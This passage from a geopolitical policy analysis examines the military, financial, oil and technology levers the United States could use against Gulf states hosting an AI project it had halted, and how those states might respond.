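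The experience of Saudi Arabia and Qatar makes it less likely that Washington simply trades chips for airstrikes. Saudi Arabia secretly attacked Iranian missile and drone sites, yet it still needs ordinary licences. Qatar is not known to have attacked Iran and spent much of the year mediating, but it got a large chip deal in November. Qatar and the United States also signed an AI partnership that month, at a Washington meeting where they discussed defence, according to Gulf News' *Middle East conflict*. Washington seems to reward several kinds of usefulness, including bases, investment and diplomacy.

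Sheltering a fleeing project would risk a privilege that Abu Dhabi fought a war for. But its war record also gives it some protection from US punishment. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) describes the UAE as increasingly important to Washington's strategy on Iran. A president who still needed Emirati airfields and tankers would hesitate to punish the UAE.

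### What Washington could withdraw, and how fast

The US government has no public plan for using its defence support as leverage against a country that hosts AI work the US has halted. The times in this table are estimates based on how the equipment works and on past disputes.

| Help | Time needed to reduce it | Main cost to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Qatar's executive order | A day | Other partners would trust US promises less |
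| Major non-NATO ally status | 30 days after notice to Congress | The same |
| Approval of new arms sales | A day, but the host would feel it over years | Lost orders for American companies |
| Interceptor deliveries | Days or weeks | Small at first; later, weaker cover around US bases |
| Technicians, spare parts and software | Weeks | Weaker cover around US bases |
| Satellite warnings | Hours | Host batteries that help protect Americans would react later |
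| US-operated air defence batteries | Weeks | American troops would be exposed unless they left too |
| Bases and combat aircraft | Months | The blockade of Iran and any new strikes would be harder to carry out |

Interceptors would be the easiest thing for Washington to withhold. It could say that its own forces needed the missiles first, without announcing a penalty. It did something similar in June 2024, when it delayed deliveries to other customers so that Ukraine could have more. The contracts under which the US government sells weapons abroad also let it suspend deliveries when the national interest requires. A ruler would understand why the deliveries had stopped, and Washington could resume them as soon as he sent the researchers home.

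The Trump administration has already withheld military support from a country at war. In March 2025, after a public row between Trump and Ukraine's president, it suspended military aid to Ukraine and then stopped sharing some intelligence. It restored both about a week later, once Ukraine had accepted an American ceasefire proposal. This is good evidence that Washington can use such a threat quickly and get a concession. But the United States had no bases in Ukraine, so the pause did not endanger American troops. If it withheld intelligence from a Gulf state, the host's crews might notice a missile too late to stop it hitting an American barracks or a Microsoft data centre.

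Saudi Arabia has also faced this kind of pressure. In April 2020, according to press reports, Trump told the crown prince that he could not stop Congress from pulling US troops out of the kingdom unless oil producers cut their output. The producers agreed to a record cut ten days later, though Saudi Arabia had its own reasons to want higher prices, so the threat may not have been decisive. In 2021, the Biden administration removed several American air defence batteries from the kingdom as part of a wider shift of forces to other regions. The Houthis were still firing at Saudi Arabia, so its leaders saw that the US could withdraw the batteries even while the kingdom was under attack.

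A US threat to close a base would be much less believable this winter. US forces need the Gulf to enforce the blockade and protect shipping, and moving an air operations centre would disrupt both. Iran would also see a public break between Washington and a Gulf host as an opportunity. Washington would more likely slow some deliveries and leave the ruler unsure what might follow. It would go further only if it thought the halted model was itself a grave danger, such as by helping someone build a biological weapon.

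### Does the war make defiance less likely?

A US threat to withdraw protection works only if the protection is worth having. On one view, the war proved that it is. The UAE had to stop hundreds of ballistic missiles in ten weeks, and only a few countries make interceptors that can do that. More fighting may come next year, since Trump said in November that he might resume strikes if diplomacy failed. A ruler who quarrelled with Washington now would have depleted interceptor stocks and face a hostile Iran whose missiles could arrive within minutes. On this view, no AI project could be worth the risk of losing US protection.

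The opposite view is that the war showed how little protection Gulf states gain by obeying Washington. Gulf governments advised against the war, and Iran attacked them largely because they hosted American forces. The June agreement between Washington and Iran then left out important Gulf security concerns, as Pinfold and Ghuloom (2026) complain in *Gulf states deserve a deal that delivers regional calm*. Drawing on Gulf officials and diplomats, Nakhoul (2026) concluded in *Analysis-Gulf recalibrates as Iran emerges intact from war* that confidence in US protection was "deeply shaken" and that Iran had come out of the war politically stronger. If American protection is unreliable even for loyal partners, a ruler loses less by giving up some of it.

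American protection had already failed Qatar before the war. On 9 September 2025 Israel, another American partner, bombed a meeting of Hamas leaders in Doha, killing five Hamas members and a Qatari security officer, according to JURIST's *Trump announces formal US commitment to Qatar*. Hosting the largest US base in the region did not prevent the attack. The White House called it an "unfortunate incident" and promised that it would not happen again. Qatar responded by seeking a stronger American promise, and Trump issued his executive order 20 days after the strike.

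Saudi Arabia also sought protection from Pakistan. On 17 September 2025, eight days after the Doha strike, the two countries signed a defence pact that treats aggression against either as aggression against both. Officials had been discussing the pact for a long time, so the strike cannot have been its only cause. Pakistan has nuclear weapons and a large army, and it helped defend the kingdom in 2026. But it is not known to have attacked Iran, and it hosted talks between Iran and the United States. The pact seems to have left Pakistan plenty of freedom to stay out of the main fighting.

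The Gulf states have continued to seek other partners. Saudi Arabia and Qatar signed a defence cooperation agreement in Riyadh on 30 November, although the announcement mentions no duty to fight for each other. During the war, Israel sent the UAE an Iron Dome air defence battery with soldiers to run it, France sent fighter jets and Australia sent a surveillance aircraft. Most of these partners are close to Washington and would come under pressure to stop helping a host that defied a US halt. None of them, nor China, is known to have offered to replace American satellites and interceptors on the scale the UAE needed in March.

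The evidence for hedging is therefore strong, but it concerns the next decade more than the next few months, because new interceptor factories and alliances take years to build. A halted team would need an answer within weeks, while the host was still restocking American missiles. All three governments have also moved closer to Washington since the war began, through fighting, mediation or chip deals, whatever their officials say privately about its reliability. The war has probably made them less willing to defy a halt while the standoff with Iran lasts.

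The pressure would vary among the three states. Saudi Arabia is under fire from the Houthis and would feel a delay in interceptor deliveries first. Qatar has small armed forces and relies most on the American presence, but Washington would find Al Udeid hard to replace and values Qatar as a mediator. The UAE has the most room to bargain because it has the widest mix of air defences and has done the most for the American war effort, but it is also the state Iran has attacked most.

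## Western capital markets and the dollar

The United States could put financial pressure on a Gulf host without weakening the defense of American bases, which withholding missiles would do. The US Treasury has used such pressure in the UAE twice since August, against the local branches of an Egyptian and a Pakistani bank. Even very rich states are exposed to it, because they keep much of their savings in Western markets and because dollar payments anywhere in the world normally pass through banks in the United States.

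### What the funds own, and where

Roll (2026), in *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, counts five funds from the three states among the largest and most active in the world: Saudi Arabia's PIF, Qatar's QIA, and the UAE's Abu Dhabi Investment Authority (ADIA), Mubadala and ADQ. A newer Abu Dhabi fund, L'imad, is absorbing ADQ.

| State | Main funds | Assets | Citizens (rough estimate) | Assets per citizen |
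|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | ADIA ($1.2 trillion), Mubadala ($358 billion), ADQ ($251 billion) | $1.8 trillion | 1.2 million | $1.5 million |
| Qatar | QIA | $524 billion | 350,000 | $1.5 million |
| Saudi Arabia | PIF | $1.2 trillion | 20 million | $60,000 |

The Emirati and Saudi totals are Global SWF estimates reported by EnterpriseAM, and the Qatari total comes from Phenomenal World's *Nvidia in the Gulf* (2026). The totals appear to predate the war. Estimates of PIF's size vary widely, and MEED Mashreq Industry Insight's *Beyond oil* gives only $941 billion. The three Emirati funds belong to Abu Dhabi alone, so fund wealth per Abu Dhabi citizen is even greater than the table suggests.

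The Gulf economies are too small to absorb all this money. A fund that invested only at home would also lose value when oil prices fell, which is when its government would most need to draw on it. ADIA therefore aims to hold 45–60% of its portfolio in North America and 15–30% in Europe. On assets of $1.2 trillion, that is $540–720 billion in North America, nearly all of it presumably in the United States, and $180–360 billion in Europe. QIA publishes no such breakdown, but it owns a lot of London property and large stakes in European companies. PIF, by contrast, held only about 17% of its portfolio abroad at the end of 2024.

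These funds have kept investing in Western markets during the war. The five biggest spenders in the three states invested almost $26 billion between March and May, mostly in developed countries, according to Fortune (2026).

No fund says how much it could turn into cash within a month. ADIA's targets suggest that listed shares and bonds make up between half and three-quarters of its portfolio, and it could sell many of these within weeks. PIF would find that much harder. Zawya reports that 37% of PIF's portfolio is in alternative assets such as property, infrastructure and private companies. Much of the rest is in big stakes in Saudi companies, including Aramco and the country's largest bank, which PIF could not sell quickly without causing a sharp fall in the Riyadh stock market.

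### Saudi Arabia needs lenders

Saudi Arabia also has to borrow to cover its deficit, which it expects to reach about $65 billion this year. The kingdom sold $12 billion of dollar bonds in January 2025 and another $11.5 billion a year later, largely to Western investors. It has also cut back its building projects. PIF wrote down the value of its largest ones by about $8 billion in 2024, the planners of the desert city Neom have scaled back its centrepiece, and in January 2026 the kingdom suspended work on the Mukaab, a 400-metre cube planned for Riyadh.

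A quarrel with Washington would probably make investors demand higher interest before it made them stop lending. If the kingdom borrowed to cover its whole $65 billion deficit, one extra percentage point would cost it $650 million a year. It could afford that, although the cost would grow with each year's new debt. Losing access to the bond market would be much worse. Washington could cause this by barring Americans from buying new Saudi government bonds, as it did with Russian ones in stages from 2019. The kingdom would then have to borrow more from its own banks, cut spending or draw on its central bank's reserves, which were about $450 billion before the war. Those reserves would cover about seven deficits of this size, but people would start to doubt the currency well before the reserves ran out.

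Abu Dhabi and Qatar sell bonds too, mostly because borrowing is cheaper for them than selling good investments. Qatar's deficit in the first nine months of this year equalled less than 3% of the Qatar Investment Authority's assets. Either state could go years without selling bonds.

### The dollar pegs

The UAE central bank promises to exchange dollars for dirhams at a fixed rate of about 3.67 dirhams to the dollar, and Saudi Arabia and Qatar make similar promises at 3.75 and 3.64 riyals. A fixed rate suits countries that sell oil and gas for dollars and import most of what they consume, but it lasts only while the central bank has dollars to sell. If residents feared sanctions, they might all move their savings into dollars at once, and the central bank would have to supply those dollars.

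The UAE could withstand a good deal of this. *U.A.E. Asks U.S. for a Wartime Financial Lifeline*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, puts its reserves at $270 billion in April, and The National's *What are currency swap lines and how do they work?* (2026) puts them at more than $300 billion in May. Even so, its central bank governor went to Washington in April to discuss a swap line, in which two central banks exchange currencies and reverse the exchange on a set date. This would let the UAE get dollars cheaply in an emergency. The governor called the idea precautionary. In Khaleej Times' *UAE in talks with US for currency swap line to boost trade* (2026), the trade minister calls belonging to the small group with such lines "an elite matter" and denies that the country wants a bailout.

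US officials told the Journal that the Federal Reserve was unlikely to approve a swap line. The Treasury could offer one from its Exchange Stabilization Fund without asking Congress, but Atlantic Council's *What swap, Gulf?* notes that the fund has a ceiling of just over $40 billion and that Argentina and Mexico may need part of it. No agreement is known to have followed. The UAE has swap lines with other countries, including a 5 billion dirham line with Egypt that it renewed in September (Cabral 2026, *UAE and Egypt renew Dh5bn currency swap deal to enhance economic development*) and a larger one with China. But these two lines supply Egyptian pounds and yuan, so neither would do much to defend a dollar peg.

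Refusing a swap line would therefore be an easy penalty for Washington to impose. It would be mild in calm times but would hurt more if investors were already pulling money out. The UAE could then borrow dollars against its US government bonds, but the quickest way to do that also goes through the Federal Reserve.

### Payments through New York

When a company in Dubai pays a Korean supplier in dollars, its bank usually draws on an account at a New York bank, which passes the money on. This arrangement is called *correspondent banking*. The euro and the yuan are poor substitutes for now. EnterpriseAM's *How correspondent banking works* (2026) cites a Federal Reserve index of each currency's international use, which gives the dollar 64.9, the euro 23.9 and the yuan 3.1.

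Under section 311 of the Patriot Act, the Treasury can find that a foreign bank is of "primary money laundering concern" and bar American banks from keeping accounts for it. On 28 August it proposed this for the five UAE branches of Banque Misr, an Egyptian state bank. It alleged that they had processed $1.8 billion for 103 companies that might be linked to Iran. National Law Review's *FinCEN Proposes to Designate Banque Misr UAE* explains that American banks would also have to take reasonable steps to stop other foreign banks from passing on the branches' payments. On 2 December the Treasury proposed the same measure for the UAE branches of Pakistan's United Bank Limited, citing $775 million of suspect payments. It also sanctioned an employee at a Dubai branch, according to Khaleej Times' *UBL's UAE branches to stay open* (2026).

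Even a proposed ban can destroy a bank. When the Treasury proposed a section 311 ban on the Latvian bank ABLV in 2018, depositors rushed to withdraw their money, and ten days later the European Central Bank declared ABLV failing or likely to fail. Banque Misr was much better protected because its UAE branches account for less than 5% of its assets. The Treasury had not made the Banque Misr ban final by 13 October, more than six weeks after proposing it.

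The UAE's central bank reacted quickly in both cases. It opened an urgent examination of Banque Misr's branches within a day or so (CNA's *Egypt's Banque Misr reviews US Iran sanctions notice* (2026)) and a month later gave preliminary approval for another Egyptian state bank to buy them. It let United Bank Limited's branches stay open, and in that case it seems to have known what was coming. WAM's *CBUAE issues statement regarding branches of United Bank Limited operating in UAE* (2026) says the central bank had spent the previous weeks examining the branches and had found violations.

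This cooperation was easy, since both banks had foreign owners and the suspect payments may have helped a country that was bombing the UAE. A central bank that disciplines a Pakistani lender over Iran might not close the account of a laboratory the president had invited. The Treasury was also careful, sparing Emirati-owned banks both times and limiting each proposal to the foreign bank's branches in the UAE.

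Section 311 would also be awkward to use against a halted project's bank, because paying researchers and buying electricity are not money laundering. The case would be stronger once the project itself was under sanctions, since violating sanctions is one of the crimes that can underlie a laundering charge in US law.

### Data-centre loans and investment review

Private lenders might act before any bank lost its access to dollars. AI companies depend heavily on debt. Alexander cites a JP Morgan forecast that companies will issue $1.5 trillion of bonds for AI over five years, and a Morgan Stanley forecast of $800 billion in private loans. Loan contracts commonly let the lender stop paying out, or demand early repayment, if the borrower deals with anyone under US sanctions. If G42 or Humain put a sanctioned team in a data centre built with Western loans, it could lose the financing for the whole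 building. Either company could avoid this by using a site it had funded with its own money. Abu Dhabi could also repay the lenders, which Saudi Arabia would find harder.

Washington could also slow the funds' purchases in the United States. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), which the Treasury chairs, reviews foreign acquisitions for risks to national security, and the president can block or undo a deal. These reviews matter to funds that buy whole companies. PIF spent about $29 billion in 2025 on the video-game maker Electronic Arts, going by the shares EnterpriseAM reports. Mubadala announced its purchase of the American investment firm Fortress in May 2023 and took a year to complete it, partly because of the committee's review. Political opposition can undo a deal even after the committee approves it. In 2006 the committee cleared a Dubai company, DP World,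 to run terminals at several American ports, but opposition in Congress forced the company to sell those operations.

The Trump administration has promised faster reviews for investors from friendly countries. It could stop giving a host's funds faster reviews without announcing a penalty, and the funds would notice within months. But the delays would also hurt American companies seeking the funds' money, including AI laboratories in which Gulf funds already hold stakes.

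### Sanctions on the project and those who serve it

If quiet measures failed, Washington could sanction the project itself. The usual legal basis is the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). The president would declare a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" wholly or largely from abroad, and issue an order describing who could face sanctions. The Treasury would then name the project's company and its leaders, which could take a day once the order was ready. The Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs, but the Act's text explicitly allows the president to block property.

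American banks would have to freeze the company's assets, and Americans could no longer do business with it. The same restrictions would apply to any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties. The project would lose its American software subscriptions, customers and suppliers at once.

Sanctions might affect the researchers even more. An American who kept working for the company in Abu Dhabi would be providing a service to a sanctioned party, and the law applies to US citizens wherever they are. A wilful breach carries up to 20 years in prison. Unlike the kill-switch bill, sanctions would therefore apply to individuals abroad. Some of the team would probably go home, especially if Washington gave them a few weeks to resign without charge. Colleagues of other nationalities would have less to fear.

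The project's lawyers would have at least one serious argument, which is that IEEPA does not let the president restrict the exchange of "informational materials". Two federal judges relied partly on this exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's orders against TikTok. A team that published its weights or research might claim the same protection. The exemption would help much less with salaries, rent and chips, and it does not cover certain information that US export rules control.

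*Secondary sanctions* would extend the pressure to foreigners who dealt with the project. The president's order could let the Treasury penalise anyone who gave the project material support, or cut off a foreign bank's access to accounts in New York. The threat would be much more believable against some of the project's suppliers than others.

A commercial bank would be the easiest target. The project's account would be worth very little to it compared with its dollar business, so a private warning from the Treasury would probably be enough to make it close the account. G42, as the project's landlord, would be harder to target, because sanctions on it would disrupt its American tenants, as an Entity List ban would. The Treasury could license those tenants to stay, or sanction only the subsidiary that owned the data hall, but in the second case G42 could move the team elsewhere.

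The power supplier is the least likely target of sanctions. Taqa generates and distributes much of Abu Dhabi's electricity, and its customers include homes, hospitals and American companies. It is now part of L'imad, which will oversee more than 250 subsidiaries, including Etihad Airways. Sanctions on L'imad would by default also apply to every company in which it owns at least half.

The US government learned how awkward such ownership chains can be when it sanctioned the Russian metals company Rusal in April 2018. Aluminium prices jumped, and European governments complained that their factories would run short. The Treasury repeatedly extended the deadline for customers to stop dealing with Rusal, then lifted the sanctions in January 2019 after the company's main owner reduced his stake.

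A determined ruler could also find a bank with little to lose from US sanctions. China kept using the Bank of Kunlun for trade with Iran after the United States cut the bank off from the US financial system in 2012. Abu Dhabi could pay the team through a small local bank in dirhams, which don't need to pass through New York. The largest costs of a first training run would be local or already paid. At about 3 kilowatts per chip, running 35,000 chips for 100 days would take roughly 250 million kilowatt-hours, or about $18 million of electricity at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Sanctions would therefore do more to drive away staff and customers than to stop the training run.

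### Freezing a state's own assets

None of these measures affects the host government's own savings, but in the extreme case Washington could freeze those too. This would be simple to do, because a custodian bank such as BNY or State Street keeps a fund's American shares as electronic records. If the Treasury ordered the custodian to block the account, the fund would still own the shares but could not sell them or collect the dividends.

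In the largest precedent, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and others froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves, nearly half the total, within days of Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. Only about $5 billion of that was in the United States. Most was in Europe, mainly at Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks around the world, so an American order alone would have achieved very little.

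The Gulf states are much more exposed to Washington than Russia was. Based on its own allocation targets, the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority holds at least $540 billion in North America, more than a hundred times the Russian reserves that the United States could freeze. If a ruler expected a freeze and tried to sell first, selling even $100 billion of American shares and bonds within a few weeks would attract attention, and the proceeds would be dollars in a bank that Washington could reach.

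A freeze is still very unlikely. Washington froze Russian assets after the largest invasion in Europe since 1945, and earlier targets, such as Iran in 1979 and Libya in 2011, were also adversaries. No US president has frozen the sovereign savings of a country that was hosting American bases and fighting alongside American forces. Other governments that hold US debt would wonder what kind of dispute might put their own money at risk. A freeze would also undermine an arrangement that has served the United States since the 1970s, in which Gulf states sell oil for dollars and invest the proceeds in American markets. Washington might consider a freeze if it believed the halted model could kill as many people as a war, but probably not otherwise.

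### What a mild penalty achieved

The UAE has already faced a much weaker form of financial pressure. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons. In March 2022 it put the UAE on its "grey list" of countries under increased monitoring. Listing does not impose sanctions, but banks elsewhere tend to check payments from the country more carefully, which makes them slower and more expensive.

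The UAE had begun to prepare before the decision, setting up an office in 2021 to coordinate its work against money laundering. After the listing, it increased inspections, roughly tripled its fines between 2022 and 2023, and cooperated more with foreign police. The FATF removed it from the list in February 2024, after 23 months. The European Parliament thought this was too soon and delayed the country's removal from the EU's own list, which came in 2025.

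The grey listing seems to have done the UAE little direct economic damage. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that grey listing cuts a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP, which for the UAE would have been nearly $40 billion a year. Yet foreign direct investment, one part of those inflows, rose from about $23 billion in 2022 to $31 billion in 2023, while Russian money was also pouring into Dubai. The government still worked hard to get off the list, which suggests that it cares a great deal about being a respectable financial centre.

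The UAE gave up less than its reforms might suggest. Better inspections and larger fines fitted its own plans for Dubai and Abu Dhabi, and none of the FATF's demands required the president to abandon a project he valued. Extradition was a harder test. In June 2022, three months after the listing, Dubai police arrested two of the Gupta brothers, businessmen wanted in South Africa for corruption. In 2023, a UAE court refused to extradite them.

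The episode is therefore decent evidence that mild pressure can make the UAE tighten its rules, but weak evidence that such pressure would make a ruler expel a team he had invited. The pressure also worked slowly. In the time the UAE spent on the list, a project needing 100 days for its first training run could have completed seven such runs in a row.

### How far Washington would go against an ally

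Washington would probably begin with steps it could deny or quickly reverse. It could delay its reviews of the funds' American purchases, ignore the request for a swap line and have Treasury officials call the project's bank. It would then sanction the project's company and its leaders. The threat of these sanctions is believable because they would cost American business almost nothing and frighten the American researchers. Secondary sanctions on a small bank or a new subsidiary might follow. Penalties on G42 or Humain as a whole would need a much angrier president, and a ban on buying Saudi government bonds is less likely still.

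The UAE would feel the early steps most because so much of its economy depends on foreigners trusting it with their money. Even a rumour that the US Treasury was looking into an Emirati bank could lead depositors to withdraw funds. Saudi Arabia has less of that business to lose but would suffer sooner if lenders became nervous. Qatar is the least exposed in everyday finance because it is a small banking centre and does not need to borrow. Its savings, however, would be as vulnerable to a freeze as Abu Dhabi's.

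If Washington ordered a halt alone, European governments might oppose sanctions in support of it, but their banks would probably obey the sanctions anyway. When Trump restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, the EU forbade its companies to comply with many of them, yet most large firms left Iran to keep their access to the American market. Washington could therefore use sanctions to isolate a small project without European consent.

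Washington would have much more trouble isolating a state. If the markets in London, Frankfurt and Tokyo stayed open, Saudi Arabia could still sell bonds in euros or yen. Washington also couldn't repeat the grey listing by itself, because the FATF decides by consensus and has no standard on AI. If US allies joined the halt, many of these limits would disappear, because European regulators would have their own reason to act against a host.

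## What the Gulf states could do in reply

A ruler deciding whether to shelter a fleeing project would ask how much each penalty would hurt the United States, and how much of what he lost he could buy elsewhere. If a penalty would hurt both sides, he might expect only a warning. The Gulf states have some means of hurting the United States, through their money and oil. They could also turn to China, which makes its own AI chips.

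### Gulf money in American laboratories

Emirati funds own shares in three leading American AI labs. MGX was one of the main backers of OpenAI's $6.6 billion fundraising in October 2024 and later invested in xAI, according to Phenomenal World. In February 2026 it co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic. Qatar's QIA has invested in Anthropic and xAI, and Humain put $3 billion into xAI before Musk merged it with SpaceX.

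These stakes are worth a lot of money but bring little control. EnterpriseAM notes that Anthropic's October filing for its stock-market listing names no Gulf shareholder, because none held the 5% that would have required disclosure. Investors then expected a valuation of at least $1.5 trillion, so a Gulf fund could own nearly $75 billion of Anthropic and still hold less than 5%, far too small a share to direct the company.

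Selling the shares would be a poor form of retaliation. Anthropic received the money when it issued them, so a later sale on the stock market would not take any back. The sale might lower the share price, which would make it harder for the company to raise money, but the fund would then get less for the shares it was selling.

Refusing new money would hurt more, at least for a laboratory that spends more than it earns. Phenomenal World cites reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has been trying since early 2026 to raise $50 billion or more from the Gulf's largest funds. Losing that money could force OpenAI to slow its expansion or accept worse terms elsewhere. Anthropic is less exposed than it was a year ago because it can now sell shares to the public. The big cloud companies are even less exposed because they pay for much of their building out of profits. Their combined capital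 spending this year should exceed $800 billion, over twice what all six Gulf monarchies sent abroad in 2024.

The funds would also harm their own investments by helping a team leave. If senior researchers took OpenAI's newest model to Abu Dhabi, they would be taking it from a company that MGX partly owns. OpenAI's executives might ask Washington to be lenient with the UAE to protect Stargate, but they would also have good reason to ask Abu Dhabi to send the researchers home.

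### The trillion-dollar pledges

The UAE has promised to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years, and Saudi Arabia has promised up to $1 trillion. In May 2025 the White House announced an agreement with Qatar to "generate an economic exchange" worth at least $1.2 trillion. That is a vaguer commitment, but the head of Qatar's sovereign wealth fund said it planned to invest $500 billion in the United States over a decade.

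The amount of this money that has arrived is hard to measure, because the totals mix investment with purchases and with deals that companies might have made anyway. An early version of the Saudi pledge, for $600 billion, included nearly $142 billion of arms sales. The UAE's pledge works out at $140 billion a year, or $35 billion a quarter. Between March and May this year, the five busiest state investors across all three countries spent almost $26 billion combined, some of it outside the United States. The comparison is rough, because those were months of war and the pledge may also include private companies' spending, but it suggests that the UAE was well behind an even schedule.

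The Saudi promise is even less plausible. A trillion dollars is more than 80% of everything PIF owns, and the kingdom is borrowing to cover its deficit. Its record on an earlier promise is also poor. By October 2018, the kingdom had signed for only about $14.5 billion of the $110 billion in arms sales that Trump announced in 2017.

A ruler would therefore lose very little by suspending a pledge, and doing so would embarrass a president who often cites these totals as proof of his success. But the US might never have received the money anyway. The threat would be stronger if it applied to a particular factory or data centre with American workers already on site.

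### How much American technology companies need the Gulf

American cloud companies want Gulf sites, but so far they could manage without them. Microsoft has said it will spend $15.2 billion in the UAE between 2023 and 2029, which is less than 2% of what the big cloud companies are expected to spend worldwide in 2026 alone. OpenAI has more at stake in Stargate UAE, but most of it hasn't been built yet.

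A chip cutoff would be one of the cheapest penalties for the United States to impose, because Nvidia sells few chips to the Gulf at today's volumes. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will sell 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. The 70,000 that Washington approved for G42 and Humain in 2025 are about 1% of that. Even the 500,000 a year in the preliminary US–UAE agreement would be less than 9%, and most of those would go to American companies. Demand also exceeds supply, so other buyers would probably take any chips the Gulf could no longer buy.

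American dependence on the Gulf states could grow. Freifeld reported in July that the looser export rules for the UAE would create new revenue for American technology firms, which those firms would fight to keep. Humain's chief executive wants 6.6 gigawatts of AI capacity in Saudi Arabia by 2034, which Phenomenal World equates to 6–7% of the world's AI work. Saudi Arabia has built only a tiny part of that capacity so far, but if American companies came to rely on a share of that size, breaking with Riyadh would be much more painful for Washington.

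### Oil

Higher oil prices would hurt many more Americans than a quarrel over data centres. American drivers pay a price that depends on the world market, even though the United States exports more petroleum than it imports and buys little of its crude from the Gulf. In normal times Saudi Arabia and the UAE hold most of the world's spare production capacity. A ruler angry with Washington could retaliate without announcing a boycott, by declining to pump more oil when the president asked.

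Holding back oil could even pay for itself. Suppose a country exports six million barrels a day and holds back half a million. A 9% price rise would keep its income about the same, since 5.5 × 1.09 is about 6. Any larger rise would leave it better off. Saudi Arabia led a large production cut in 2022 over American objections, so Washington would take the possibility seriously. Prices are also more sensitive to supply cuts than usual while Iran is attacking ships near Hormuz.

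But the host could not raise oil prices for the United States alone. Most Gulf oil goes to Asia, so China, India, Japan and South Korea would also pay more, just when the host wanted their support. Other producers, including American ones, would drill more if high prices lasted. The UAE's economy also depends on the oil trade through Hormuz, and the country fought this year to keep that trade moving.

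Qatar has no comparable means of retaliation. It sells mostly gas, and the United States is the world's largest exporter of liquefied natural gas, so American companies would profit if Qatar cut its exports.

Oil is probably Saudi Arabia's best means of retaliation. It would suit a long dispute over sanctions better than a quick one over a team of researchers, because Washington could impose early penalties within days, while a production cut would take weeks to affect American petrol prices.

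### World Liberty Financial and the new Congress

Abu Dhabi also has a business tie to the president's family through Tahnoon's $500 million deal for 49% of the family's cryptocurrency company, World Liberty Financial. The president's son Eric signed the agreement on 16 January 2025. The buyers were to pay half up front, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Defends Sons' Crypto Business*. Of that $250 million, $187 million was to go to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to entities linked to the family of Steve Witkoff, now the president's Middle East envoy.

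MGX later used World Liberty's USD1 to invest $2 billion in Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. USD1 is a stablecoin, a digital token that its issuer promises to exchange for one dollar. The issuer holds the dollars that customers pay for the tokens and can earn interest on them. At 4% interest, $2 billion would earn $80 million a year.

World Liberty and the White House deny that any of this influenced policy. The company's spokesman says neither Trump nor Witkoff was involved in the share sale and calls claims of a link to chip exports "100% false", according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions* (2026). The White House says the president's assets are in a trust managed by his children. In an interview broadcast on 8 November, Trump said he knew nothing about the business. When asked whether foreign investors believed they were buying influence,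 he answered "I don't know", according to IBTimes UK's *Every President Has Had This Problem*.

No one has shown that the UAE received chips in exchange for the money. In June, Democratic staff of the Senate Banking Committee published a report alleging that several Emirati investments had preceded American decisions that helped the UAE. The timing is suggestive, but the UAE had been asking for chips since the Biden administration and had also offered investment and military help. The US Constitution forbids federal officeholders from accepting certain payments from foreign states without Congress's consent. Lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers this deal, and no court has ruled that it does.

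Democrats will have more power to investigate when they take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Senator Elizabeth Warren, who calls the deal corrupt, is likely to chair the Banking Committee. Senator Richard Blumenthal has given World Liberty until 4 January to hand over records, and Representative James Walkinshaw has talked of subpoenas and sworn testimony.

The inquiries could extend to Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Tehran Times' *Trump family took billions from Arab monarchies* cites a Washington Post report that Democrats have warned all three governments that they should expect questions and would risk their standing in Washington by refusing to cooperate. The Iranian newspaper has an interest in embarrassing these governments, but the payments and gifts it lists are well known. They include the $2 billion that PIF invested with Jared Kushner, the president's son-in-law,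 in 2021 and the Boeing 747 that Qatar gave the Pentagon for the president's use.

The investigations make it risky for a ruler to count on these ties to make Trump lenient. If Trump ordered a halt and then let Abu Dhabi ignore it, Democrats would say that Emirati money had bought his silence, and they would have the power to demand documents. To prove them wrong, he might punish the UAE more openly than he otherwise would. His term also ends in January 2029, and a laboratory would need protection for longer.

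Congress could add its own penalties. Democrats have introduced legislation to block $1.9 billion of arms sales to Qatar over the aircraft. Trump could veto such a measure, but senior members of the foreign affairs committees can also delay arms sales informally.

### What Chinese chips could replace

Chinese technology is already common in the Gulf. Huawei, Alibaba and Tencent have built data centres there, and many of the region's telephone networks use Huawei equipment, according to The Week's *How the Gulf has emerged the newest battleground in global AI race* (2026). Aramco uses models from DeepSeek. In September, Al-Monitor's *China holds its ground in Middle East AI race* (2026) linked to a report that Saudi Arabia had chosen the Chinese developer MiniMax for an Arabic model.

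Chinese models would partly make up for the loss of American ones. Many are free to download, so a ministry in Riyadh could keep running one whatever Washington or Beijing decided. But a fleeing project would most need machines to train a new model, and downloading a finished one does not provide them.

Huawei makes the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's chips. Its newest chip, the Ascend 950, can perform 2 quadrillion operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic. Nvidia's B300, the processor in the GB300, can perform 13.5 quadrillion, or 6.75 times as many. In the 8-bit arithmetic that many developers now use for training, Epoch finds that the Ascend 950 is about half as fast as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. The gap with the B300 is smaller in memory speed, since the 950DT, the better version of the Ascend 950, moves data half as fast.

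Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by linking more of them. It plans to ship a system of 8,192 chips this quarter, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Such systems use much more electricity for the same work, which would matter less in the Gulf than in most places. Epoch considers large systems Huawei's best area, but notes that the company has not published the measurements needed to judge them.

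Software is a bigger obstacle for a team in a hurry. Nearly all American researchers write their training code for Nvidia's software, CUDA. Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is much less mature. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it couldn't complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. That may be changing, since Head Topics' *US Chip Curbs Push Chinese AI Labs Toward Huawei Ascend Processors*, a news aggregator's summary from November, says that DeepSeek is now training its next main model on Huawei chips. An American team would still have to adapt its code to unfamiliar machines, which would probably take several months.

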